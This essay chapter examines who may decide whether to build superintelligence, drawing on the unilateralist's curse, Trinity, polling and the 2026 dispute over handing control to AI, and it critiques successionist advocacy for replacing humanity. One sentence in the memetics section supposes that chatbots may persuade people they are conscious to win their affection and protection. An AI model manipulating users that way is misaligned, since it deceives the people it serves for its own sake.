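It would be dangerous to let each developer decide alone, even if all of them were wise and well-meaning. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

Suppose that 20 independent actors could each take a step that would do more harm than good. Each studies the evidence honestly and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the step to be good. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, which leaves about a 64 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. The most optimistic actor therefore decides for everyone, however cautious the others are.

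The danger falls quickly if more than one of them has to approve.

| How many of the 20 must approve | Chance that the harmful step goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 11 (a majority) | less than one in a billion |

If each still acted alone, they could bring the total chance of a mistake down to 5 per cent only by cutting their individual error rates to about 0.26 per cent, roughly one-twentieth of the original rate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore think people in this position should be more reluctant to act than their own judgment suggests. They could, for example, talk to the others first or go along with what most would decide.

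Physicists faced a version of this problem in 1939. Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues not to publish experiments that pointed towards an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway, and then American physicists who had withheld their results published them too.

AI companies are less independent than the 20 actors in the example. They read the same research, hire one another's staff and face similar commercial pressures, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If all 20 actors always erred together, the chance of a harmful step would be 5 per cent, the same as for one actor, and a vote would not reduce it. A vote of AI companies would therefore protect people much less than the table suggests. Outsiders with different information and nothing to gain would be more useful.

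The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of the 20 could block a good step, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there would be a 64 per cent chance that somebody blocked it. This is a fair objection to giving everyone a veto, and people could die during the delay. But extinction is permanent, whereas those who survive a mistaken delay can end it.

### Two earlier decisions made for everyone

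In 1942, the physicists planning the atomic bomb considered whether the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This would release more heat, which would make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe worked out that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die away.

Häggström recounts that three physicists later examined the problem more closely. They thought ignition of the atmosphere was very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". He compares this to OpenAI's call for further research on GPT-4. The physicists' report is dated 1946, so the people who approved the Trinity test of July 1945 cannot have read it in that form, but they knew about the worry and went ahead.

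Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe insisted there had never been any real chance. Taken literally, Compton's limit amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, almost none of whom knew the bomb existed.

The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Their expertise was a good reason to trust their calculation, but it did not give them the authority to accept whatever risk remained. They could also no longer say that Hitler would build the bomb first, because Germany had surrendered in May, although the war with Japan went on. AI developers have less knowledge to rely on than the physicists did. Bethe had a well-tested theory of how hot gas loses energy, but nobody has a comparable theory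 of what a superintelligence would do.

Astronomers have had a more public argument about whether to send messages to extraterrestrials. In 1974, a team used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send one towards a cluster of stars about 25,000 light years away. Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested that it might attract hostile visitors. In 2015, Elon Musk and a number of scientists signed a statement asking that nobody send such messages before a worldwide discussion. Two years later, a group led by Douglas Vakoch sent a message to a star only 12 light years away.

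Vakoch argued that any civilisation able to reach the Earth could already pick up its radio and television signals, so a deliberate message would add little danger. He may be right, but many organisations have access to a powerful transmitter, and it took only one of them to decide for everybody, which is how the unilateralist's curse works. Musk's position is also awkward, because he wanted a worldwide discussion before anyone sent a radio message, yet his own company xAI is trying to build superhuman AI without one.

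### What the public says

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatories.

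The second condition is unusual because it would let the public reject a superintelligence even if scientists agreed it would be safe. The statement does not define "strong" or specify whether the public means Americans or everyone.

The Future of Life Institute published the statement with a poll by the firm Bryson Gillette, which questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that respondents first read a definition of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and were told that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Some 64 per cent then said that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody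 ever should. Those who said nobody ever should made up 30 per cent of all respondents. Only 5 per cent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because it counts everyone who did not choose the fastest option as an opponent of the race. Bryson Gillette classed 16 per cent of respondents as supporting continued development under current conditions and another 16 per cent as ambiguous. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder, said that the institute had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, although it had asked only 2,000 people in one country.

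When asked who should decide about superhuman AI, respondents chose international scientific organisations most often, then government regulators and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth. Fifty-eight per cent thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, which gives Bostrom and Decker some support. But most respondents also wanted proof of safety first, so they seem to want much stronger assurances of safety than AI companies now offer before pursuing longer lives.

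Newer polls include more direct questions about survival and control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers American adults, while Mousicos reports on a Bryson Gillette survey of registered voters. Teslo describes a Blue Rose Research survey about the futures that AI companies present as success. The table paraphrases the questions.

| Poll | People asked | Question | Answer |
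|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The same | The same | Which of four paces of development comes closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 (from Mousicos) | 1,000 registered US voters | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed |
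| Blue Rose, November 2026 (from Teslo) | Just over 2,000 US adults | Should humans make all major decisions? | 68% yes |
| The same | The same | Would you want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI? | 59% no |
| The same | The same | Would you push a button to stop AI from advancing? | 58% yes |

The answers depend on the choices people are given. Only 30 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to stop AI development, but respondents could also choose to slow it down, and many did. When Blue Rose asked about a button that would stop AI, 58 per cent said they would push it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The button result alone doesn't show that most people want a permanent ban.

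An earlier Blue Rose survey also shows why people should not treat AI and superintelligence as the same subject. Of the 6,594 people Blue Rose Research (2026) questioned in March, 44 per cent were optimistic about the future of AI and 41 per cent were pessimistic, but 69 per cent thought a superintelligent AI would be harmful. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, accuses the firm of putting a "science-fiction hypothetical" ahead of the more balanced finding, and objects that the survey tested a political advert claiming that AI would eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years. The complaint about the advert is fair, but superintelligence is hardly science fiction when several companies say they are building it. Someone can also like today's AI and still not want to be ruled by a far more capable one.

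The polls mostly agree that people want humans to keep control of AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten do. A researcher quoted in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* says people are fairly comfortable with AI having a role, "just not letting it make the final call".

Americans make up only about 4 per cent of the world's population, and a poll cannot waive anyone's claims, even in the country where it is held. But polls can count against a developer who relies on hypothetical consent, because anyone who says that people would accept the gamble if asked must explain why most of those who have been asked object. Teslo points out that people who build AI put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more and offer in return a future that most Americans say they do not want.

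### The quarrel over handover

In October 2026, Scott Alexander published an essay defending handover. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, which he says almost everyone in AI safety opposes. Supporters of handover still put human interests first, but think well-designed AIs might serve those interests better if they were in charge.

In *Handing over humanity*, published on 11 November, Teslo (2026) replied to this way of thinking. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and was struck by how casually people there discussed it. A man who builds AI at one of the big companies told her that he didn't prefer permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it better than everyone dying. Teslo asked what democracy would mean in such a world, and what part the consent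 of most of humanity would play.

Parekh estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. She based the estimate on her conversations, so it is an informed impression at best. It also seems to include people who expect a handover without wanting one, like the man she quotes. They might gladly help to prevent a handover if they thought they could.

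The dispute reached the heads of the companies on 25 November. The Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) states that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. They reason that once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse. This confuses skill with authority. Being better at managing a person's savings does not give a stranger the right to take them.

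Mills quoted two rivals, neither of whom named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman had said earlier in the month that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Both work for companies that have said they intend to build superhuman AI, and neither man offered the public a say in that decision in these remarks.

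Amodei answered the same day. He called the suggestion that he favoured surrendering free will "absurd" and said that handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He had mixed views about letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

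The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply had not addressed his earlier remarks. On 5 December, Williams's LessWrong post *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argued that it was reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also repeated Teslo's estimate, but presented it as the share of people who support a handover, not including those merely resigned to it.

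Most of the remarks that Mills collected fit the distinction Amodei draws. Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but also that humans should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. For example, people can let an AI drive and still write the traffic laws. A remark in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less well. He imagined an economy in which AIs distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he presented this as one possibility and added that the AIs' decisions could be derived from human values, so it is weak evidence that he wants a handover. His colleagues' statements are better evidence about the company than about him.

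The distinction may be hard to maintain. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's AI, Claude, was writing over 90 per cent of the company's code by September and speeding up work on its next model. People can hand over each task for a sensible reason until they no longer understand the whole well enough to take it back. They would then have handed over control without deliberately choosing to. Amodei seems aware of the danger, since he said that AI's freedom to build more powerful AI may need limits.

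### Moving the decision to a legislature

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Elected politicians, instead of companies, would then decide whether to build such systems.

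The bill has not become law. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize building the kinds of AI that already exist. This objection is serious if the list of precursor traits is that broad, because the danger of extinction cannot justify banning systems that don't pose it. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which he wants the next Congress to take up. Newsweek reported that Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

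A legislature has a better claim to decide than a company does. Voters can remove its members, its debates are public, and a later legislature can repeal a mistaken ban. But a majority in Congress has no more authority over the lives of dissenters than any other majority, and about 96 per cent of the people at risk live outside the United States and cannot vote in its elections.

People abroad cannot vote in American elections, which matters more when a law permits a risk to them than when it prevents one. Congress does not need a Mongolian herder's consent to stop an American company from endangering him, just as a mother does not need her neighbours' consent to stop her son from throwing stones at their windows. But no American election can give Congress the standing to authorise the company to endanger him. People abroad who hoped for a cure from AI could complain about a ban, but a foreign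 legislature that refuses to risk their lives has not taken anything that belonged to them.

International law already contains a similar idea. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The smelter operated lawfully in Canada, but in 1941 an international tribunal ruled that no state has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada had to pay compensation, and the smelter had to limit its smoke. A country that licensed a dangerous superintelligence would expose other countries to a much worse hazard, and no tribunal could award damages after human extinction.

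An American ban would not bind companies in other countries, so the herder would still be at risk from them. Protecting him would take an agreement among all the countries able to build a superintelligence. They could make one without asking every person on Earth, because a country does not need people's permission to promise not to endanger them.

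## Is it wrong to argue publicly for replacing humanity?

A treaty that stopped companies from building a superintelligence would still leave people free to argue for building one. Even if they are mistaken about the successor, it isn't necessarily wrong to argue for it. "Advocating" a successor can also mean several different things.

Suppose Nora, a philosopher, becomes convinced that artificial minds should replace humanity. She defends the idea in a paper, then goes on podcasts to persuade the public to choose it. She writes to talented engineers, urging them to join a company that hopes to build a successor, then takes a job there and helps build it. When voters turn against the project, she tells her colleagues to launch the successor regardless of what anyone else wants. Her opinion never changes, but by the end she is helping to put everyone at risk.

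Most real advocates have gone only part of the way. Shiller defended replacement in a journal. Sutton was trying to persuade people when he said that "we should not resist succession" (quoted in Lovely's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*).

### The case for free argument

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that people should be free to profess any doctrine, "however immoral it may be considered". A silenced opinion may be wholly or partly true. Even a false one is useful, because people who never have to defend their beliefs come to hold them as prejudices.

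These reasons apply well to successionism. It may be partly true, since artificial minds could matter morally. It also forces people to say what would be lost if humanity ended, which few had needed to do before. Scheffler's and Frick's answers are more useful than mere disgust at the question.

Mill did accept a limit. A newspaper may print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but a speaker may deserve punishment for saying the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. There, the words become "a positive instigation to some mischievous act", and the mob may act before anyone can answer. For Nora, the equivalent would be speaking to a meeting of wavering engineers who could launch the successor that evening. Nobody outside the room could reply in time, whereas other philosophers have years to reply to her paper.

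The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave speakers even more protection in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). He argued that if a speaker convinces a listener that a harmful act is worth doing, and the listener does it, the government may not use that harm as a reason to restrict the speech. The listener acted on their own judgment, he reasoned, and people who think of themselves as autonomous could not let the state decide which reasons they may hear. This principle does not protect speech that supplies the means to cause harm. For example, Scanlon thought the government could stop an inventor from publishing a simple recipe for nerve gas. By the same distinction, the government could not censor Nora's paper, but it might stop her from publishing the code for a dangerous successor.

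Scanlon later thought this principle was too rigid because, for example, it would make even some controls on misleading advertising hard to justify. In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), he treated the listener's autonomy as one interest among several, to be weighed against those of speakers and bystanders. The change matters for successionism because almost everyone a successor would replace is a bystander. Nora's listeners can judge her argument for themselves, but a farmer who has never heard of her may die because they found it convincing.

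Mill and Scanlon were mainly concerned with what society may punish or prevent. But people can have a right to say something and still be wrong to say it. A man who tells a widow at the funeral that her husband was a fool should not go to prison, but he should have kept quiet. So even if Nora has a right to publish her views, she may have moral reasons to be careful about how she does it.

### When persuasion endangers other people

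Jeffrey Howard argues for stricter limits in *Dangerous Speech* (2019). People have a duty not to endanger others, and he thinks they can break it by persuading someone to violate another person's rights. Both the speaker and the person who acts are then responsible. If a man talks a jealous friend into killing the friend's wife, he can't excuse himself by saying the friend made up his own mind.

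Howard concludes that freedom of speech does not include a moral right to speak in this way. He treats whether governments should ban such speech as a separate question, because they may abuse the power and because answering a dangerous speaker may work better than prosecuting one. American law is much more permissive than his moral view. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

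On Howard's view, whether Nora acts wrongly depends largely on what she asks her listeners to do. If she persuades them to have no children, they violate nobody's rights, and Shiller, who rules out force, asks for little more than that. But if she urges engineers to launch a machine that has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, she is asking them to impose a grave risk on billions of people who have not agreed to it. Persuading the public to choose a successor is harder to classify, because she might be asking each person to decide about their own life or asking a majority to accept the risk for everyone else.

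Some listeners may also do things Nora never recommended. Suppose a million people hear her podcast, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of turning violent because of it. The chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. The same would be true of popular speeches about abortion, animal farming, or the danger that AI companies will kill everyone. If a foreseeable risk of one violent listener were enough to make speech wrong, it would be wrong for almost anyone to argue in public about a serious injustice. It must also matter whether the argument supports violence, and whether the speaker could have made the same point more safely.

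When Nora starts recruiting engineers, the question becomes whether she is complicit, meaning that she shares responsibility for a wrong other people carry out. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single airman made much difference to the destruction. Kutz argues that each airman was still accountable for it because he deliberately took part in what they did together. By this reasoning, Nora can't excuse her work on a dangerous successor on the grounds that the company would otherwise have hired someone else. The engineers she recruited can't use that excuse either, and she shares some responsibility for their work.

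It is less obvious whether an engineer's support for replacing humanity makes it worse for her to build a dangerous machine. Two engineers might build identical machines, each with a 1 per cent risk of causing human extinction. One would be horrified if her machine killed everyone, and the other would be content as long as the machine was happy. Both expose their neighbours to the same danger. But the second engineer has less reason to report a worrying test result or delay the launch, so in practice her machine may well be more dangerous. An employer could reasonably want to know an engineer's views on this.

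### "Selfish tbh"

In July 2025, Michael Druggan, who was then working at xAI, wrote on X that humans could pass the torch to a more intelligent species. Another user replied, "I would prefer my child to live." Druggan answered, "Selfish tbh [to be honest]", and later deleted the post.

xAI dismissed him soon afterwards. According to TechIssuesToday, he announced on X that he had lost the job because of his posts there about AI philosophy. The article contains no statement from the company, so this explanation is Druggan's own.

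Druggan had given his reasons in a longer post, which imagined a future AI that mattered morally 10^100 times as much as a person. He argued that it would be extremely selfish of him to stop such an AI from ever existing, even if it endangered him or those he loved most. Suppose the chance of creating this AI were only one in 10^80, roughly the chance of picking one particular atom at random from the observable universe. Its expected significance would still equal that of 10^20 people, more than 12 billion times the present population. By this reasoning, almost any crime would be justified if it made the AI's creation very slightly more likely. The argument depends entirely on the premise that a mind could matter so much more than a person, and Druggan gave no reason to believe it.

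On 19 July he defended what he called the "worthy successor" movement, borrowing Faggella's phrase. He wrote that nobody in it was anti-human and that "We don't want bad things to happen to humans for no reason." The words "for no reason" weaken the reassurance, because the dispute is about whether a magnificent AI would be a good enough reason. He has also said that in his ideal future humans and superintelligence would coexist peacefully, and that he sees extinction as a risk worth taking, not as a benefit. His view is milder than his critics suggest, but he is still willing to accept that risk for everyone else.

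Druggan's longer post was about what he himself should be willing to lose. His reply, which was more a demand than an argument, called a parent selfish for refusing to lose a child, as if the parent were the one who would die. Adults may call one another selfish, and as moral criticism the remark was no worse than many others on X. But selfish people keep what they ought to share, and a child's life isn't the parent's to share. The child had no part in the conversation, and even the parent's agreement would not have waived the child's claim to go on living.

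He had still only made a remark, without threatening the child or asking anyone to do anything. It was alarming because he worked for a company that was trying to build superhuman AI, whereas the same opinion from a stranger with no such job would have been easy to ignore.

Whether xAI should have dismissed him is a separate question. Mill worried that employers, as well as governments, could silence people. He thought that for anyone without independent means, being "excluded from the means of earning their bread" could do so as effectively as prison. Musk seemed to agree in August 2023, when he promised to pay the legal bills of anyone whose employer had treated them unfairly because of a post on his platform. But an airline may ground a pilot who writes that some crashes would be worth it, even if the pilot has never flown carelessly. Passengers need to be able to trust the pilot, and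 the public has at least as much reason to want trustworthy engineers at xAI.

It isn't clear that safety was the company's motive. TechIssuesToday also reports that another xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, resigned in February 2025 after the company told him to delete a post or lose his job. His post ranked an unreleased xAI model against its competitors and had nothing to do with extinction, which suggests that xAI is strict about what its staff post in general. If xAI wanted to protect the public, dismissing one outspoken employee was a poor method, because colleagues who agreed with him could keep their jobs by saying nothing.

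### Extinctionists and the Palm Springs bombing

People argued for human extinction long before anyone lost a job over it, and most of them have rejected violence. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement and Benatar, for example, only want people to stop having children. But in 2025 a man who shared some of their views carried out a bombing.

On 17 May, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people and killing himself. According to Lawfare, the FBI said that he had acted with "nihilistic ideations", and a manifesto believed to be his describes him as a "promortalist", a label from the fringes of antinatalism. Antinatalists believe that people should not have children, because life involves suffering and a baby cannot consent to being born. The Long Beach Post reviewed online writings and an audio recording and found that Bartkus followed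 Gary Mosher, a New Jersey man who invented a radical branch of antinatalism called efilism, from "life" spelled backwards, and promoted it for years in hundreds of YouTube videos.

The attack had nothing to do with AI, and an efilist would have little reason to welcome a successor that could suffer. But it raises the question of what anyone who argues that humanity should end owes to the victims if a listener commits violence.

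Whether such advocacy is wrong depends partly on what the speaker taught. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* quotes a leading efilist who said that if someone could end suffering tomorrow, "probably anything is justifiable". Someone who kills after accepting that principle has applied it, though perhaps foolishly, since one bomb could never end all suffering, whereas someone who commits murder after reading Benatar has ignored an important part of his view. Condemning an attack afterwards does little to distance a speaker from it if he taught that anything is justifiable. None of this makes Mosher legally responsible for Bartkus's crime, or shows that he wanted it.

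Successionists who rely only on adding up welfare have a similar problem, since nothing in the earlier calculation ruled out killing. An advocate who publicly makes such a calculation and says that nobody should use force ought to explain why. Otherwise, a reader convinced by the calculation may treat the ban on force as mere politeness.

GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremism online, describes a website Bartkus left behind. It had jokes for people who already knew efilism, and a list of questions and answers that explained the ideology to outsiders and taunted its opponents. The researchers think he knew that few people had heard of efilism. The attack brought publicity, which he may have wanted. The Intercept published *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) two days later, and many people presumably learned the word from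 articles like it.

This gives peaceful advocates new duties. They should condemn the attack without using the attention to recruit, and say which of the attacker's beliefs they reject, since a general statement against violence will not persuade a follower who thinks violence follows from their teaching. If followers write to them about hurting people, they should try to dissuade them and warn the police when the danger seems real. They need not abandon a peaceful belief because a murderer shared it, just as vegetarians need not start eating meat because one of them burned down a slaughterhouse.

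Joking about extinction could also make it seem more acceptable. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, people commit atrocities in simulated worlds for fun, and violently destroying humanity becomes a popular topic that they can always pass off as humour, even as some of them begin to mean it. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how people behave. But a speaker who half-jokes that humanity should end can't control whether the audience takes the idea seriously.

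It would be unfair to blame Faggella or Sutton for a bombing by a man who wanted the opposite of a flourishing successor. The comparison is more useful as a warning about who has the power to act on their views. Truthdig estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred efilists, and they have no means of ending humanity, while some of the people who say they would accept a successor are trying to build superhuman AI.

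### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains why people might come to believe in a successor whether or not they should. Memetics treats ideas as competing for room in people's minds, much as genes compete to be passed on. Kulveit thinks ideas do especially well when they relieve an uncomfortable conflict between other beliefs.

People who build AI have many such conflicts. They have usually heard the argument that it could be disastrous, and they want to think of themselves as good. Some are sad that machines may make human achievements pointless. They may want to be on the winning side, and they have grown up with centuries of evidence that technology makes life better. Kulveit predicts that they will be drawn to any story in which they are heroes, they are on the right side of history, and the future will be good. Many accept the story that careful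 people should build AI before careless ones do. Fewer resolve the conflict by deciding that being replaced would be wonderful.

Kulveit argues that such a story can be assembled from ideas people already find attractive. The case against racism can be extended to suggest that preferring humans is bigoted. Moravec and Sutton compare AI to humanity's children, and e/acc appeals to a law of physics. AI chatbots may spread gentler versions, such as talk of "partnership" or "cosmic evolution", because a chatbot that convinces people it is conscious can win their affection and protection.

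Wright (2026) argues almost the reverse in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*. He thinks the old dream of escaping biology gave powerful people in the industry a motive to build superhuman machines despite the danger, while Kulveit thinks that building the machines makes the dream attractive. Both could be right about different people, but neither measured how often his explanation applies. Kulveit's theory also fits Moravec poorly. When Moravec announced in 1987 that "This is the end", robots could barely cross a cluttered room, so he can't have felt very guilty about the danger they posed. One reader told Kulveit that many successionists have probably never felt the fear or sadness he describes, because they assume that progress is good.

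Another reader objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write nearly the same essay about AI safety. This objection is strong, because people who warn about AI also get to be heroes and to feel that history will vindicate them. Kulveit answered that he has similar concerns about how belief in AI doom spreads. He added that, in his impression, explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken almost any ideology. If he is right, the explanation can't help anyone tell a true ideology from a false one. For example, a woman may believe that smoking causes cancer only because she dislikes the smell of smoke, and her belief is still true.

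The origin of a belief affects how much weight other people should give to the fact that someone holds it. If half the engineers at an AI company thought a successor would be good for the universe, outsiders would have a reason not to treat this as expert opinion because, as Kulveit points out, the belief is very convenient for the engineers. But readers can check the premises of Shiller's argument without trusting him, so it would be no weaker if he had thought of it to comfort himself.

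Kulveit does offer some direct objections in an appendix. He says that most people want their children to inherit the future, so a successor would mainly have to use force or trickery to replace humanity. He overlooks the possibility that people might choose to dwindle, though he is probably right that most don't want to. He also accuses successionists of switching between two claims. When challenged, he says, they defend the modest claim that some kind of successor might be desirable one day. Otherwise they talk as if this showed that the successors companies are likely to build soon would be good. Listeners can check for this switch without knowing the speaker's motives.

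### Advocates with and without power

Shiller's paper is close to a model of how to defend a frightening idea. He says openly that his conclusion is human extinction, sets out his premises so that others can attack them, and rules out killing. His readers are adults who can ignore him, and he could not carry out the plan himself. If Nora went no further than this, it would be hard to say whom she had wronged, even if her conclusion were badly mistaken.

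Other advocates are harder to defend. Someone who tells frightened teenagers that they are holding back the universe is exploiting people who may not be able to judge the argument. Nobody knows whether the successor will be conscious, so someone who says that it will be is misleading the people who are being asked to give up their future. An adviser who owns shares in the company that would build the successor should say so. People who might die deserve a better answer than "sentimental nonsense", which is how Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI, according to Lovely.

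Openness also matters. At the invitation-only symposium in New York that Samuel described in Vox, Brad Carson could object to the speakers' plans for humanity, but members of the public could not. Although academics often meet in private and may be more candid when they do, everyone else has a good claim to hear what people who build AI conclude about whether humanity should survive it.

Critics can object that an AI developer who advocates a successor always does more than speak, because the head of a company can also hire people who agree with him, raise money on the strength of his vision and decide which tests a model must pass. According to legend, Henry II of England asked in a rage whether no one would rid him of his troublesome archbishop, Thomas Becket. Four knights heard him and murdered Becket in Canterbury Cathedral in 1170. A farmer who said the same thing in a tavern would only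 have been complaining. Howard's duty not to endanger others is stronger for powerful speakers, because their listeners are more likely to act and better able to.

"Never" is too strong, since an engineer can write an essay about the distant future without affecting anything her company does. But the objection does apply to Musk, whose post about the biological bootloader would have been idle speculation from almost anyone else. The post had 5.6 million views by the time Torres copied it. Some of Musk's staff probably saw it, and they might reasonably have wondered whether he still wanted them to put human survival first.

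The objection can't show that developers should keep such opinions to themselves. If they did, they would go on building the same machines, and the public would know less about why. A regulator, an investor or a parent is better off knowing that the head of an AI company would be satisfied with a world without people. Wright also notes that the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas that stand in the way of progress. Because he published that opinion, critics can at least answer it, which they couldn't do if he had expressed it only through his investments.

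Developers who favor replacing humanity owe an explanation of how that opinion affects their work. Torres quotes Sam Altman as saying that if he weren't involved in building AI, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. A developer who takes that question seriously could say publicly what risk the company would accept and who outside it could stop a launch. That outsider would need the power to stop a launch even if everyone inside the company was certain that the successor deserved to exist.
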